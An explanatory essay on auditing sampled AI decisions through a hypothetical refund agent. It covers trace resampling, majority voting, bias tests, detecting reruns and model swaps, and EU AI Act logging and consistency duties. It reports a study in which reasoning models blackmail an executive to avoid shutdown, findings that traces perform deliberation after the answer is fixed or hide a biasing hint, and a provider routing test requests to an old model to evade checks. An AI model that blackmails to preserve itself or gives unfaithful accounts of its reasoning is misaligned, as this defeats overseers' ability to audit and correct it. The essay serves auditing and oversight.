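A trace shows only one route to a decision. On the night shift, the model declines in 35% of runs because its reasoning puts policy first, and in another 25% because its reasoning favors caution and it can't refer the request. An auditor who reads one refusal therefore has a 58% chance of seeing the policy argument and a 42% chance of seeing the cautious one.

The trace may also be a poor record of how that run reached its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated when nine open models settled on an answer internally. They converted the models' intermediate calculations into token probabilities and checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 30%, then whether it had already appeared in the trace. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% to 92% across combinations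 of model and benchmark.

In 58% of the flagged mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps barely affected accuracy. The measure tracks only the correct answer, and the models always took the most likely token, so the figures may not apply to sampled decisions without an answer key. But they do show that a trace can look like deliberation when the outcome is already fixed.

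### Cutting a trace and continuing it

An auditor can test what part of a trace contributed to the decision by resampling:

1. Cut the trace just before a chosen sentence, have the model continue it many times, and count the decisions.
2. Cut the trace just after that sentence and do the same.
3. Compare the two decision distributions.

If the auditor cuts off one of the refund agent's refusals just before the word "policy" and samples continuations from there, 35% of them decline, compared with nearly all when the cut comes just after the word. A later sentence such as "I must therefore decline" also precedes a refusal nearly every time, but it has almost no effect on the decision, because the continuations would have declined without it.

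Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Thought Branches* to a fictional scenario in which a model reading company email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take for the motive.

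Removing a sentence once isn't enough to test this, because the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. They measured the change in outcomes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i),

where p_i and q_i are the probabilities of outcome i without and with the idea. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

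Self-preservation statements stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and their absence changed the outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects, so the plan seems to have mattered more than the stated motive.

Editing a trace by hand is a less reliable test. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the traces. Sentences written by people or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome, while sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An auditor who relies on handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that an idea has no influence.

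### Influences that no sentence reveals

Macar and colleagues also studied influences that the trace never mentions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the opening sentences of that trace after it, and sampled 100 continuations.

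The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was pasted in. The increase was usually gradual, so no single sentence contained the error. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint. An auditor looking for one false statement could miss this influence.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, September 2026) tracks how likely each answer is throughout a reasoning trace. The researchers tested 16 open-weight models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. They generated one trace per question and sampled 16 continuations after every 16 tokens. In their opening example, 12 is the most likely answer at first, but 18 later becomes more likely.

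Models with similar accuracy often failed in different ways. In some wrong traces, the correct answer was never the most likely one. In others, it was the most likely for a while but not at the end. Sometimes it was still the most likely at the end, but the model sampled a wrong answer. A rerun from that point would usually correct this last kind of error, but not the others. Traces from one model on one task also varied more than the averages for different models or tasks did, which is another reason not to judge a policy from one trace.

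But sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate. If two answers each have a 50% chance throughout, the leader will appear to change between successive checks about 64% of the time, counting ties as the paper does. Some of the reported reversals may therefore be noise. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether the method has practical benefits, such as better error prediction.

Resampling measures how text affects later text, which need not match what happens inside the model. Macar and colleagues say their result is not definitive evidence against self-preservation, because a model's internal state may differ from what it writes. Even if an auditor removes every sentence that seems related to a customer's name, the name stays in the prompt and can affect every continuation.

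The method also takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 50 sentences needs 5,000 runs. It requires access to the trace and a service that will continue it from the middle. A check that takes less computation could help select decisions for closer study. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, sampled five short completions at each step of a trace. On school mathematics problems, a model was right 93.2% of the time when the spread of its answers never grew from one step to the next, and 81.7% otherwise.

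### Two identical claims, two decisions

If two customers submit identical claims on the night shift, and each claim is decided by a single run, the decisions will differ 48% of the time. The customer who is refused can reasonably call this arbitrary, because any reason the company gives for the refusal applies equally to the customer it paid.

Making the agent deterministic doesn't necessarily remove the arbitrariness. At temperature zero, identical claims get identical decisions, but with all three decisions available, the refund agent approves because "customer" scores only 0.13 logits higher than "policy".

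A lottery can be fair when there isn't enough for everyone with a good claim, but refunds aren't scarce in that way. A fair lottery also has to be run openly. A housing office that draws names for ten flats among 100 equally needy applicants would have to announce the odds, give everyone the same chance and prevent anyone from drawing again. The refund agent's customers don't know their odds, and nothing ensures that the odds are equal.

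A vote over 101 traces reduces the share of identical pairs with different outcomes from 48% to about 4%, but the same people then lose almost every time. If each claim is decided by a single run, a customer with five such claims would get two approvals on average and has only an 8% chance of getting none. With a large vote, all five will almost certainly be rejected.

Majority voting can lead many organisations to reject the same person. Suppose ten employers use the same model and prompt, and it recommends interviewing a certain applicant in 40% of runs. If each employer relies on a single run, all ten reject the applicant 0.6% of the time. If each takes a majority vote over many runs, all ten almost certainly do. That is a good result if the applicant is unqualified, but if the case is debatable, voting removes almost any chance of an interview.

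### Testing whether two groups face different odds

Random decisions can hide unequal treatment, and a reasoning trace is unlikely to reveal it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The résumé stayed the same, but the name varied to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They used eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, and on average 46% of decisions favoured an interview.

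Sentences that made an interview more likely tended to appear more often with a Black woman's name than with a White man's, but the correlation was only 0.25. On average, the kinds of sentence in the trace accounted statistically for 77.5% of the name's effect, and the relationship was significant for five of the eight résumés. Such biases are almost never mentioned in traces. The experiment covered one small model and prompts chosen for their variability, so it shows how a name can influence reasoning but not how common this is.

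One paired comparison can't detect such a difference. Suppose the night-shift agent approves 40% of requests under one name and 50% under another. One run under each name would give the same decision 50% of the time. If the approval rate were 40% under both names, the decisions would match 52% of the time. Whether a single pair matches therefore provides almost no information about whether the agent treats the names differently.

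For a single request, an auditor can run each version n times and compare the approval rates p̂₁ and p̂₂:

z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. With 160 and 200 approvals in 400 runs each, z is 2.8 in size, which is good evidence of a difference. An auditor needs about 390 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

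Comparing approvals alone can miss a difference in the other decisions. Suppose 400 runs under one name produce 160 approvals, 100 referrals and 140 refusals, while 400 under another produce 160, 140 and 100. The approval rates are equal, but the second group is referred to a human more often. A chi-squared test compares all the counts by adding up (observed − expected)²/expected, where the expected counts are those that equal treatment would give on average. The total here is 13.3, and under equal treatment a total at least that large would occur only about 0.1% of the time.

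To draw a conclusion about groups in general, the auditor needs many requests and several names per group. One suitable method is a permutation test:

1. For each request, calculate the difference in approval rates between the groups, then average the differences.
2. Reverse the sign of each request's difference with a probability of one half, and recalculate the average.
3. Repeat the second step thousands of times and count how often the average is at least as large in size as the real one.

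A low share suggests that the groups face different odds. The auditor should also look at individual requests, because opposite biases on different requests can cancel out.

The test should use the same decision procedure as the company, because a majority vote magnifies small differences. If 48% of traces are favourable in one case and 52% in another, a test of single runs could easily miss the difference. With a vote over 101 traces, the chance of a favourable decision is about 34% in the first case and 66% in the second.

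### Rerunning until the wanted answer appears

An employee can rerun the agent on a claim until it declines, just as a customer can resubmit a claim until the agent approves it. If the employee files only the last run, its trace will look like the trace of any other refusal, and an auditor won't be able to detect the reruns by reading it.

Selective rerunning can show up when an auditor compares many cases. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of approving each request, and staff rerun it once whenever its first answer isn't approval. The share of filed approvals then rises to 64%. An auditor who reruns 200 filed requests once each would get about 80 approvals, while the files would contain about 128. A changed model or altered records could also explain such a gap, so the auditor would need the log of calls to establish the cause.

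A vote is open to the same abuse if someone can choose when to stop it. On the night shift, 60% of traces decline, and a fixed vote over 101 traces approves only about 2% of the time. But someone who checks the count after every trace and stops as soon as approvals are ahead will eventually get an approval 67% of the time (0.40/0.60). The operator should therefore fix the number of traces or the stopping rule before the first vote.

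Researchers can report results selectively without meaning to. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that uses language models to analyse safety hazards. In an early run, its analysis covered every item on a list of safety principles, but the improvement disappeared when they repeated the test with deterministic settings. They reported this, but a researcher who had stopped after the first run would have published a lucky result.

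Their tool logs the time, model, temperature, seed, length and any error for every call to a model. It also stores a hash of the prompt and another of the response. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. By default the tool keeps only the hashes and not the text, which protects private data. An auditor can use a hash to check that a trace is genuine, but not to recover one that the company has deleted.

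An auditor can detect reruns from a log only if the log includes every call and the people who make the calls can't edit it. If the server reproduces text exactly, the operator can also derive each seed from the case number by a fixed rule. The auditor can then repeat the run and confirm that nobody chose the seed to get a preferred answer.

### Detecting a changed model

To detect an unannounced change of model, a customer can regularly run a fixed set of test requests and compare the new distribution of decisions with the old one. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of each decision. If the refund agent moves from 40% approvals, 25% referrals and 35% refusals to 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance is 0.10.

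Two batches from an unchanged agent will differ by chance, by about 0.08 on average with 100 runs each and 0.025 with 1,000. To test whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, the customer can pool the two batches and repeatedly divide them at random into new batches of the same sizes. If the random batches rarely differ as much as the real ones, the distribution has probably changed.

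The result doesn't identify the cause, which could be a new model, compressed weights, different sampling settings or a hidden instruction. A change may also affect only requests outside the test set. An update can alter a model's text without altering its decisions, so comparing features such as response length may reveal a change sooner. A provider could defeat any of these tests by recognising the test requests and sending them to the old model.

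### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logs and consistent performance apply only to high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas covered by the act's Annex III, which include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Refund decisions aren't named, so the rules probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent, though they probably would apply to an agent that screens job applicants.

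Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 12*), requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention reasoning traces, seeds or discarded runs, although its general traceability requirement could be read to cover them.

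Many current logs record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. The paper argues that this isn't enough when people and AI systems share the work, because failures often come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, if an agent refers a case to a human colleague, these logs may not show whether the colleague examined the case or accepted the agent's suggestion without checking it.

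The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This seems to refer to overall performance rather than individual decisions, so an agent that is right 90% of the time every month might comply even if it sometimes decides identical cases differently. The article could also be read more strictly, because it calls for resilience to "inconsistencies" within the system. Providers must declare their accuracy figures, but the article doesn't specify whether these should come from single runs or majority votes.

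Neither duty applies yet. An amendment signed on 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* has these dates and the same wording on consistency. Systems already in use by their start date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

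The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave compliance to later guidelines. The July amendment provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 but gives no date. Neither the two articles nor the May draft settles whether a company must log every run used to reach a sampled decision, or whether deciding identical applications differently counts as inconsistent performance.
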